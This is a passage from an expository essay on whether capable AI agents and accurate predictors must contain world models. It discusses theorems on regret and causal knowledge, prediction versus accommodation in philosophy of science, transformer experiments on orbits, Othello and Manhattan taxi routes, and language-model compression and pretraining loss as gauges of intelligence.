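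Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to interventions. A sailor may be able to predict the next hour's barometer reading and weather from the current ones. That could be enough to plan voyages, even if she doesn't know whether the barometer affects the weather. She would need to know this if somebody tampered with the barometer. Richens and colleagues make the same point formally, for variables that belong to the same state.

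### Average performance and partial information

Real agents fail at some tasks, act partly at random and don't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the results to agents like these by reducing prediction to bets with two options. If an event has a probability of 0.5 + m or 0.5 − m, and the agent makes the worse bet a fraction w of the time, then its regret is

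w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

as a share of the best possible success rate. For an event with a probability of 80%, m is 0.3, so the regret is 0.75w. An average regret of 0.03 on such bets means that the agent makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time. For an event with a probability of 51%, an agent could bet wrongly every time with a regret of less than 0.04. Low average regret is therefore good evidence that an agent can predict events that are far from even, and tells us almost nothing about the rest.

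Nayebi shows that an agent that can't see the whole state of its environment needs a memory that preserves certain differences. For example, two patients both have a temperature of 38 °C now, but one has been getting hotter and the other cooler, and each has an 80% chance of continuing in the same direction. A doctor who remembers nothing about their earlier temperatures has to make the same bet on both, and her average regret over the two is 0.375 whatever she bets. A doctor with a low average regret on such pairs must remember something that tells the patients apart.

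Even a perfect record on simple bets doesn't reveal the probabilities the agent has learned, because the agent would make the same bet on an event whether its chance was 60% or 90%. An experimenter can learn more by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent switches to the lottery when the lottery's chance passes the probability of the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, it can reach 0.15, so this method requires a very good agent.

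Nayebi also asks how far up Pearl's levels the recovered knowledge extends. If choosing an action counts as intervening, the agent's behaviour reveals the effects of interventions, at least when the agent sees the whole state, but in general it doesn't reveal the answers to counterfactual questions. The copying machine and the one that sometimes tosses a coin respond identically to an altered tape, so an agent could bet perfectly on both without knowing which is which. The exception is an environment without chance, where knowing what each action leads to also settles what would have happened.

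What an agent has to know also depends on its tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its tasks never require it to distinguish. If nobody asks the doctor to predict which way a temperature will go, she can forget the earlier readings without doing any worse. This also limits a further result of Nayebi's, that two agents that do equally well on the same tasks must have matching memories, up to a relabelling. The result holds only if regret approaches zero and neither agent remembers more than the tasks require.

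### How much a single goal reveals

The goals in the 2025 theorem are odd. Few people would want a robot to lift a part at most 24 times in 50 attempts. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call such goals unnatural and instead consider an agent that maximises a single reward over time, a common assumption in reinforcement learning. They ask how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from finding out which policy (a rule that assigns one action to each state) is best in it.

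With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues initially treat all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the consequences of two actions in a state turns an environment where one of them is best into an environment where the other is. By this symmetry, each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows down the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

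For an environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that environment could require up to 1,900 separate probabilities, so an agent that is perfect at one task may have very little information about how its environment works. The result holds for any reward that varies between states, whether or not the agent discounts later rewards.

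But n log₂ m bits is also the length of a table that lists one of m actions for each of n states. An agent could consist only of that table and still satisfy the theorem. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form an internal model must take. Their result measures how informative an optimal policy is to someone who knows that it is optimal. A designer could have worked out the policy and installed it in an agent that learned nothing.

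### Is recoverable information a model?

The theorems apply to simpler worlds than ours. Richens and colleagues assume a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, so an agent that satisfies their conditions might still fail if the rules of its environment changed. They also assume that, on every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Their proof uses only a small selection of these goals, and Nayebi assumes only good performance on average, but to apply either result, an examiner must establish that the agent is competent at the right tasks. She can't do this with a few questions, and if she already knew that the agent would succeed so widely, she would hardly need a marker of understanding.

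The theorems are more useful for explaining why robust competence and inner models go together. They also imply that if nobody can learn how an environment works, no agent of any design can learn to reliably pursue goals that take many steps in it. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that training a generally capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Brooks could reply that his robots did not need to be general.

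A deeper objection is that information an observer can recover from an agent's behaviour might not be a representation in the agent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. This matters because an agent could again pass using only a table. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts for each, the experimenter needs about 100,000 of the two-way goals to estimate all the probabilities. The agent could store the correct first move for every one of these goals in about 12 kilobytes, plus a few hundred entries for getting from one state to another. By the theorem's standard, this table would contain a world model.

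Together, the theorem and the counting argument make it less likely that the agent is using a table. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 100 sub-goals in which each sub-goal is one combination, as many as Levesque's lists of numbers. An agent that copes with goals drawn at random from such a large range can't have stored them all. If it also chooses correctly between options whose merits depend on the transition probabilities, it must be computing its choices from something that contains those probabilities, at least approximately. This is close to what people mean by an inner model. It remains unclear whether some part of the agent represents each probability or whether a set of separate rules of thumb happens to produce the right choices.

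The extraction method has one advantage over probes. A probe's results may depend partly on its user's background knowledge, as they could if someone looked for jet streams in a climate model. Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and environment, and its only input is the agent's behaviour, so the details it recovers about the environment must come from the agent.

Information recovered from an agent's choices must also be information that the agent uses. Someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation would make bad choices, and an experimenter who watched them would not recover the law, even if a brain scan could. The hybrid views require that a system use its model, so for them choices are better evidence in this respect than inner workings are, although only examining the inner workings can reveal what form the model takes. The method can also miss knowledge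 that an agent has. An agent that has an excellent model but plans badly may fail at so many goals that the experimenter learns almost nothing about the model from its behaviour.

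## Does accurate prediction show that the right structure has been found?

An agent's choices can reveal what it has learned about its environment, but often we have only a record of forecasts. Queloz and Beckmann treat accurate prediction of new data as the most direct evidence of an inner model. But a forecaster might be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the subject works.

### Forecasts that don't explain

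In the influential account given in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), explaining an event is almost the same as predicting it. On this account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the conditions beforehand. The deduction must require the laws, and its statements must be testable and true.

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. Someone who knew the laws of expansion could have predicted the drop by deducing it from them. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that prediction and explanation have the same logical form and differ only in whether we make the deduction before or after we know the event has happened. If this "symmetry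 thesis" is right, anyone who can derive accurate forecasts from true laws can also explain what they forecast.

One of the thesis's two claims is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim accept that many everyday explanations don't meet this standard. For example, someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. They call this explanation incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident just from knowing that the tyre would burst at high speed.

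The other claim is that every prediction of the right form could serve as an explanation, and Friedman's barometer is a well-known counterexample. Storms regularly follow a sharp fall in the barometer. From this regularity and the morning's reading, a sailor can deduce that a storm is coming, but the reading doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure explains both. A defender of the thesis could reply that the regularity isn't a true law, because barometers break. But restricting the regularity to working barometers wouldn't help, since even a perfect barometer's reading doesn't explain a storm.

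At sea, a sailor who knows only that a falling barometer means a storm may forecast as well as someone who knows what a barometer measures. If they both carry it up a mountain, the needle will fall because air pressure is lower higher up. The sailor will then predict a storm, but the other person will know that the climb caused the drop.

### Why new data count for more than old data

People usually give more credit for predicting a result than for producing a theory that fits it afterwards. Falsely claiming to have predicted data one had already collected seems like cheating, and *State of the field* suggests this is because we think prediction provides more support for a theory. John Stuart Mill disagreed, and thought successful predictions were well suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

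The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One man watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and predicts the next toss. Another man predicts all 100 results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. Both men predict heads for the last toss, but only the second man's prediction deserves much trust, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one person in a billion had a reliable way to foresee coin tosses, the odds would be about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1 that this man was one of them.

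Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now it hardly matters whether a man predicted the results or recited them afterwards, because the pattern is obvious to anyone who sees them. In the original version the results look random, so the man who recites them gives no sign of knowing a pattern behind them, while the other man's successful predictions suggest that there is one. Prediction therefore matters most when we can't see the structure for ourselves.

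Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a reason to favour prediction over fitting a theory to known data. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie builds a theory to fit all the data. She may have overfitted by mistaking measurement errors for part of the pattern. Penny can't have fitted errors in data she hadn't seen, and if she had overfitted the first part, she would probably have predicted the rest badly, so her success is indirect evidence that she didn't overfit.

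Indirect evidence adds little when the theories can be checked directly. Suppose both scientists publish their theories, and each theory is a curve through the same points. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well each kind of curve will predict new data. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A tenth-degree polynomial has eight more coefficients than a quadratic, so it scores better only if it makes the data more than e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. Anyone can compare the two scores without knowing who predicted what.

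Penny's advantage also vanishes if we know that Annie's method guards against overfitting, for example by penalising extra parameters. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only without such a safeguard. With one, Annie may even do better than Penny, because she has used more data. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) argues that Annie has another advantage, because data are less likely to have been manipulated if the theory came afterwards. Presumably this is because a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it.

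A direct check is harder for large neural networks. Counting parameters is a poor guide, because some models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this puzzle. Researchers therefore rely on Penny's kind of evidence and test a network on data it was not trained on. Success shows that the network has found a regularity that extends beyond its training data, but that regularity may be like the sailor's. Ptolemaic astronomy also successfully predicted new facts, even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre.

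### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network can learn to predict planets' positions without learning what moves them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and between one and ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. It treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, each about two million kilometres wide.

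The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a rule that repeated each planet's last position. By the standard of Penny's test, the network had not overfitted.

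Vafa and colleagues developed a test, which they call an inductive bias probe, to find out what the network had learned. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when several fit the data. If a network has learned that orbits depend on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which the researchers together call the state, it should rely on these quantities when it learns a new task from a few examples.

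The procedure is easiest to follow for a counter that moves along a line of five squares:

1. The researchers train a network on long lists of moves (left, right or stay) until it predicts legal moves. It never sees the squares, which are the states.
2. They invent a task by randomly assigning 0 or 1 to each square.
3. They retrain the network on 100 lists of moves, each labelled with the number of the square where it ends, and ask for the labels of other lists.
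4. They repeat this with 100 different invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.

The retrained network should always give the same label to two lists of moves that end on the same square, whatever the task, and should often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. The probe gives a score for each of these, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for predictions that carry no information about the squares. It measures only whether the network extends the examples square by square. It doesn't compare the labels with a single correct answer, because 100 examples may leave some squares unlabelled.

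The invented tasks for the planets were simple functions of the state. The retrained network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states. The way it generalized from the examples did not follow Newtonian mechanics.

### The force laws

The researchers then chose a task with a well-known answer. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers retrained the network to predict forces in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

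In a larger test, they retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which leaves out distance altogether, as did two of the others. None of the five contained both masses. As a check, they also made predictions with a simple method that received the true state and copied from the most similar examples. From these predictions, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

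Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had different laws for different samples. The formulas are weak evidence for that. All five samples came from the predictions of the same retrained network, and a program that searches for short formulas built from sines, cosines and a few other operations will return something strange whenever no such formula fits well. The results do show that the predictions were far from Newton's law, so the network's accuracy in predicting orbits did not carry over to forces.

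The comparison was also uneven, because the simple method received the masses and the network had to infer them. Inferring them is hard because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path. The researchers partly compensated by including two points from every test orbit in the retraining data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals more about the masses. That network did no better, and symbolic regression returned a force proportional to m₁ divided by eʳ.

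A more basic limitation is that nothing in the training data, which covered ten million solar systems, could have favoured Newton's laws over Kepler's for predicting positions. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed the same ellipse forever, exactly as Kepler's laws require. The experiment therefore tests whether a network will develop Newtonian mechanics when its task doesn't require it, and this network did not.

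### Legal moves and impossible streets

The line of squares and Othello gave more varied results. All the networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello. They also did well on the probe when the line had two squares, but their probe scores fell as the number of squares grew. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart. An older type of network that updates a memory after each move scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

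In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. The trained networks seemed to track which moves were legal. When the researchers retrained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards can differ in many squares and allow the same next moves, and distinguishing between them does little to help a network that only has to predict a legal move.

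In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar problem with street maps. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a starting point and a destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "east". The trained transformers chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

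The next test compared different routes to the same intersection. If two drivers are at the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions are open to both, however they got there. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. Another network, trained on random journeys, scored 0.50, though it was nearly perfect at telling different situations apart.

The researchers drew the street map that best fitted this second network's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could have produced such a map, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not like slips made by someone with a good map.

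Detours exposed the problem in practice. At each step, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. This fell to 69% when each step had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so if the test routes were similar, about a third of them would include a detour at the 1% rate. The network apparently failed on most of those. The network trained on random journeys had seen many odd routes, and 97% of its journeys were still valid when half the steps were detours.

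### Does failure on a new task show that there is no model?

A model can learn a law and still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which had been trained on large amounts of text about physics. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting the Sun, with a number for ten of them, and instructed it to fill in the other 440 numbers. The numbers were the strength of the gravitational force, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. Most of the results were poor. The models had most likely learned the relevant law, which they could easily have stated, but failed to connect the numbers with it.

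The probe has a similar difficulty. It tests whether a network uses what it has already learned when it is retrained on a few examples of a new task, and a network might have a good model that this retraining fails to use. The Othello results suggest that this happens. When the researchers retrained the transformer to say which player had more pieces, 96% of its answers were correct, compared with 75% for a transformer with no previous training. Learning to predict moves had taught it something useful about the board, despite its low scores on the probe. This fits the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, in which altering the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

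The objection shows that a low score doesn't prove a network has no model. But a model that a network can't use for anything new contributes little to robust competence or, on the hybrid views, to understanding. In Othello, networks with better scores also tended to do better on the new tasks about the board, so the probe measures something that matters in practice. Passing the probe would be stronger evidence that a network has a model than failing it is that the network lacks one, since there are many ways to fail.

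Another reply is that the network was badly designed for the job. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original orbit network and blamed its use of numbered bins to represent positions. The network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and learned this only roughly from the data. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces.

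They trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off, so the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct for errors. These networks predicted better than the ones that used bins, but they still did not become Newtonian.

What made the difference was how many past positions a network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step

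next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, so a network that sees only two would benefit from computing the force, which determines the acceleration.

The networks' internal activity matched this description. A simple probe of the network given two positions accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% for the network given 100. For the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation with two positions and 99.8% with 100. Liu and colleagues therefore call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

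The Keplerian networks predicted better than the Newtonian ones because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them, while an error in the last two positions throws off the whole Newtonian calculation. Anyone who chose between the networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would have picked the one without the force law.

This partly answers the original result. A transformer can acquire something like Newton's law without having the law built in, although the researchers had to know that two positions would be enough. But every simulated orbit had the same central mass, so the networks did not need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also did not retrain the networks on new tasks. They expect a Newtonian network to perform much better in situations unlike those it was trained on, but describe this as speculation.

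In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used a simulated cart that balances a pole to show that probes can find accurate information in a system that predicts poorly. They took a perfect description of the cart and pole and added noise to the rule for predicting what happens next. Probes could still read off the position and speed perfectly, but the predictions became inaccurate and the controller that relied on them did worse.

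The same researchers studied trained agents that contain an explicit model for predicting the results of their actions. Some agents that learned from camera images earned high rewards even though this model's predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts that had learned which actions earn rewards, and planned with the model alone. Performance dropped sharply where the model was inaccurate, so the removed parts had been compensating for its errors. The tasks involved control rather than forecasting, and most of the agents had learned only one task each, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorems about agents that pursue many goals. But it shows that a system can have a component called a world model and succeed for other reasons.

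### Better predictions of the brain, with less explanation

Scientists may have to choose between accurate prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that artificial neural networks predict neurons' responses far more accurately than earlier hand-built models, but do less to help scientists understand the brain.

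One example comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Engineers record the activity of its neurons to let people move a cursor or robotic arm by intending to. From 1986, many used a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction. A neuron fires most when the person intends to move that way and least for the opposite direction, and its firing varies with the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions. Adding up the preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires, gives the intended movement. The model is intelligible in de Regt's sense because a scientist can see without calculation that a neuron whose preferred direction is right will fire more for a movement up and to the right than for one straight up.

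The model also makes assumptions that neuroscientists now think are false, such as that the preferred directions are spread evenly. When researchers used the model to reconstruct movements from old recordings, this assumption produced clear errors. When people used it to control a device in real time, their brains compensated for the bias and the errors mattered much less. Decades of success in real-time use were weak evidence for the assumption, because people could have learned to control the device whether or not it was true. The old recordings were a better test because the recorded brain activity could not change to compensate for the model's errors.

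Later methods were more accurate but harder to understand. The builders of an artificial neural network can know every connection in it and still be unable to explain in useful terms how it makes its predictions. Chirimuuta concludes that scientists have to trade accuracy against understanding, and that a model doesn't have to be literally true to help them understand.

The trade-off concerns what scientists understand, which may differ from what a network has captured. An accurate network might contain a structure close to the brain's that nobody has yet described, or it might contain a patchwork of rules. Its accuracy on familiar recordings doesn't show which it contains. The older model's simplicity doesn't show that its structure was right either, since at least one of its main assumptions was wrong.

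### Predictions on which the rivals disagree

In some simple worlds, perfect prediction guarantees the right structure, though almost perfect prediction guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, like the streets of Manhattan. They prove that if a model allows exactly the right next steps after every possible sequence, it also allows exactly the right sequences of any length.

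They illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Dropping a disc into any column that isn't full is legal. A "model" that gives every column the same probability on every turn contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full. Two boards with different numbers of discs may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

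Which predictions succeed therefore matters, as well as how many. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. Comparing theories by their likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Observations that two theories predicted equally well leave the odds between them unchanged, however many there are, but a single observation for which their predictions differ can shift the odds a great deal.

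For orbits, a sudden change in speed would provide such an observation. If a planet moving in a circle suddenly becomes 10% faster, Newton's laws put it on an ellipse that takes it out to about 1.53 times its original distance from the star. A Keplerian network, which continues the curve through the last 100 positions, will at first predict something close to the old circle, while a network that computes the force from the last two positions can adjust almost at once. The Keplerian network is still the better predictor on undisturbed orbits. Detours provided this kind of observation for the taxi networks, and taking the sailor's barometer up a mountain would provide one for the barometer.

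An examiner has to know what the rivals are to design such a test. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since its user must specify the states in advance. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks seemed to track legal moves, but they had to think of that possibility before they could test for it. When nobody can think of a plausible rival, the best substitute is to vary the conditions as widely as possible, because this is more likely to reveal a wrong structure that nobody has thought of.

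## Do systems that compress better also perform better?

The orbit experiments showed that one network can predict very well without having found the force law. Across many systems, better predictors may still tend to be more competent. Researchers can test this with language models by measuring how many bits each model needs to encode a text and giving all the models the same exams.

### Turning a language model into a compressor

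A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses such probabilities to turn the text into a file by repeatedly narrowing an interval. One example is the sequence 0, 0, 1 from the source whose digits repeat 90% of the time.

1. The interval starts as the numbers from 0 to 1. The first digit is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, so each gets half, and the 0 selects the part from 0 to 0.5.
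2. The second digit has a 90% chance of being another 0, which therefore gets the first nine-tenths of that part, from 0 to 0.45.
3. A 1 now has a chance of only 10%, so it gets the last tenth, from 0.405 to 0.45.

The sender transmits the binary digits 01101, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.40625 and 0.4375, inside the final interval. The receiver runs the same predictor, divides the interval in the same way and recovers the sequence exactly. The code is five bits long, two more than the original sequence, because the predictor gave the last digit a low probability. On long sequences, the likely digits offset these extra bits because they barely narrow the interval.

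*Language Modeling Is Compression* applied the method to three datasets of one gigabyte each: English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. *Language Modeling Is Compression* gives the size of each compressed file as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
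| PNG, an image format | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. It worked on chunks of 2,048 bytes, so it had to pick up the regularities of each image or recording from the earlier part of the same chunk. A small network compressed Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

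The last column adds the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total is about 140 times as long as the text it encodes. This is a problem for anyone who identifies understanding with the shortest total description. Chinchilla's total for Wikipedia is more than 400 times as long as gzip's, yet hardly anyone would say that gzip understands Wikipedia better.

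One reply is to count more data, as with Newton's laws. Chinchilla saves 0.24 gigabytes more than gzip on each gigabyte of text, so its total would be shorter after about 580 gigabytes of similar text. Another reply is that the parameters are the wrong thing to count. The sender and receiver could both start with the same untrained network and train it on each chunk after decoding it. The total would then include only the training program and the surprisals during training, which are large at first. This gives large networks much shorter totals, but it makes a model's "length" depend on how one chooses to transmit it.

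Most comparisons of compression with performance don't count the size of the model. They therefore test whether good predictors are competent, but provide little evidence about whether understanding is the shortest total description of the model and the data.

### Compression and exam scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 publicly available language models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, they also measured how well the models compressed about 100 million characters of related text (web pages, code or mathematics papers). They used the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

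They measured compression in bits per character, because models split text into tokens differently. This figure is the average loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character, as *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) explains. Suppose one model needs 2 bits per token and its tokens average four characters, while another needs 1.5 bits per token and its tokens average two and a half characters. The second model needs fewer bits per token but more per character (0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first).

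Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). Scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas. Two models with unusual designs fitted the line as well as the others.

Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relation when the text didn't match the task, such as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. Scores on a benchmark drawn largely from real exams had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks.

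Some models scored better than their compression predicted. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series were well above the line in mathematics. They also gave suspiciously high probabilities to the wording of the benchmark questions, which suggests that they had trained on some of those questions, and the researchers left these models out of the fit. Leaving them out was reasonable, since the evidence of exposure didn't depend on how far they were above the line, but it made the correlation stronger. Another series was consistently above the line in programming. The researchers suspected that it had trained on similar tasks, but they had no way to check and kept it in the fit.

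A more basic difficulty is that larger models with more training tend both to compress better and to score better, so the correlation can't show whether improving compression in some other way would also raise scores. For example, a programmer might save many bits by improving a model's predictions of indentation and brackets without helping it solve any more problems.

The study also covered only "base" models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. After assistant training, a model is no longer a general-purpose compressor. In 2024 this seemed a minor restriction, because many researchers believed this training changed a model's abilities very little.

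### The pretraining records of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its own models over four years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the core of modern AI as "training a compressor" on a very large body of data, with most other techniques used to harness the result. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use this kind of measurement as a common gauge of progress.

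The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the average surprisal per token, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that they had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that last model, the loss fell from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 47%.

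*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The cause is uncertain, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent speed-up may not help much in predicting how fast loss will fall from now on.

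The measurements are also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Unless the figures correct for that change, the earlier and later models are not strictly comparable.

Even if the figures are right, loss and competence did not improve together. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities improved faster on three of four measures during this period, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) adds that the pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and that the change came from OpenAI's models. In 2026, OpenAI's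 loss departed from its trend, while two broad indices of capability stayed on theirs. To explain this gap, the evaluation group METR has hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Much of the mismatch has a simple source. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which replied to OpenAI with its own loss curve and several comparisons. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of them:

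| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 compress almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 compresses best of the four models but has only the third-highest score. Compression and score are almost uncorrelated across these models, but the four examples were chosen to illustrate a weakness, so they don't show how common that weakness is. Three versions of Claude with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

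How much this matters for understanding depends on what reinforcement learning does. Raschka holds that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training helps it access that knowledge. In that case, GPT-4o and o3 might contain much the same inner model of a subject, with o3 better at using it. Under the hybrid views, o3 would then count as understanding more, because understanding requires a system to use its inner model. If reinforcement learning also builds new internal structure, loss doesn't measure part of the inner model either. In both cases, ranking these systems by loss would put GPT-4.5 above o3.

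### Counting the tools as well

Perplexity measures only a model's own predictions, so reasoning before an answer or using a calculator or search engine doesn't lower it. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose measuring the whole system instead. They count the bits a sender needs to convey a target, such as a chess move or an answer to a question, to a receiver that has a language model and its tools. A better system needs fewer bits.

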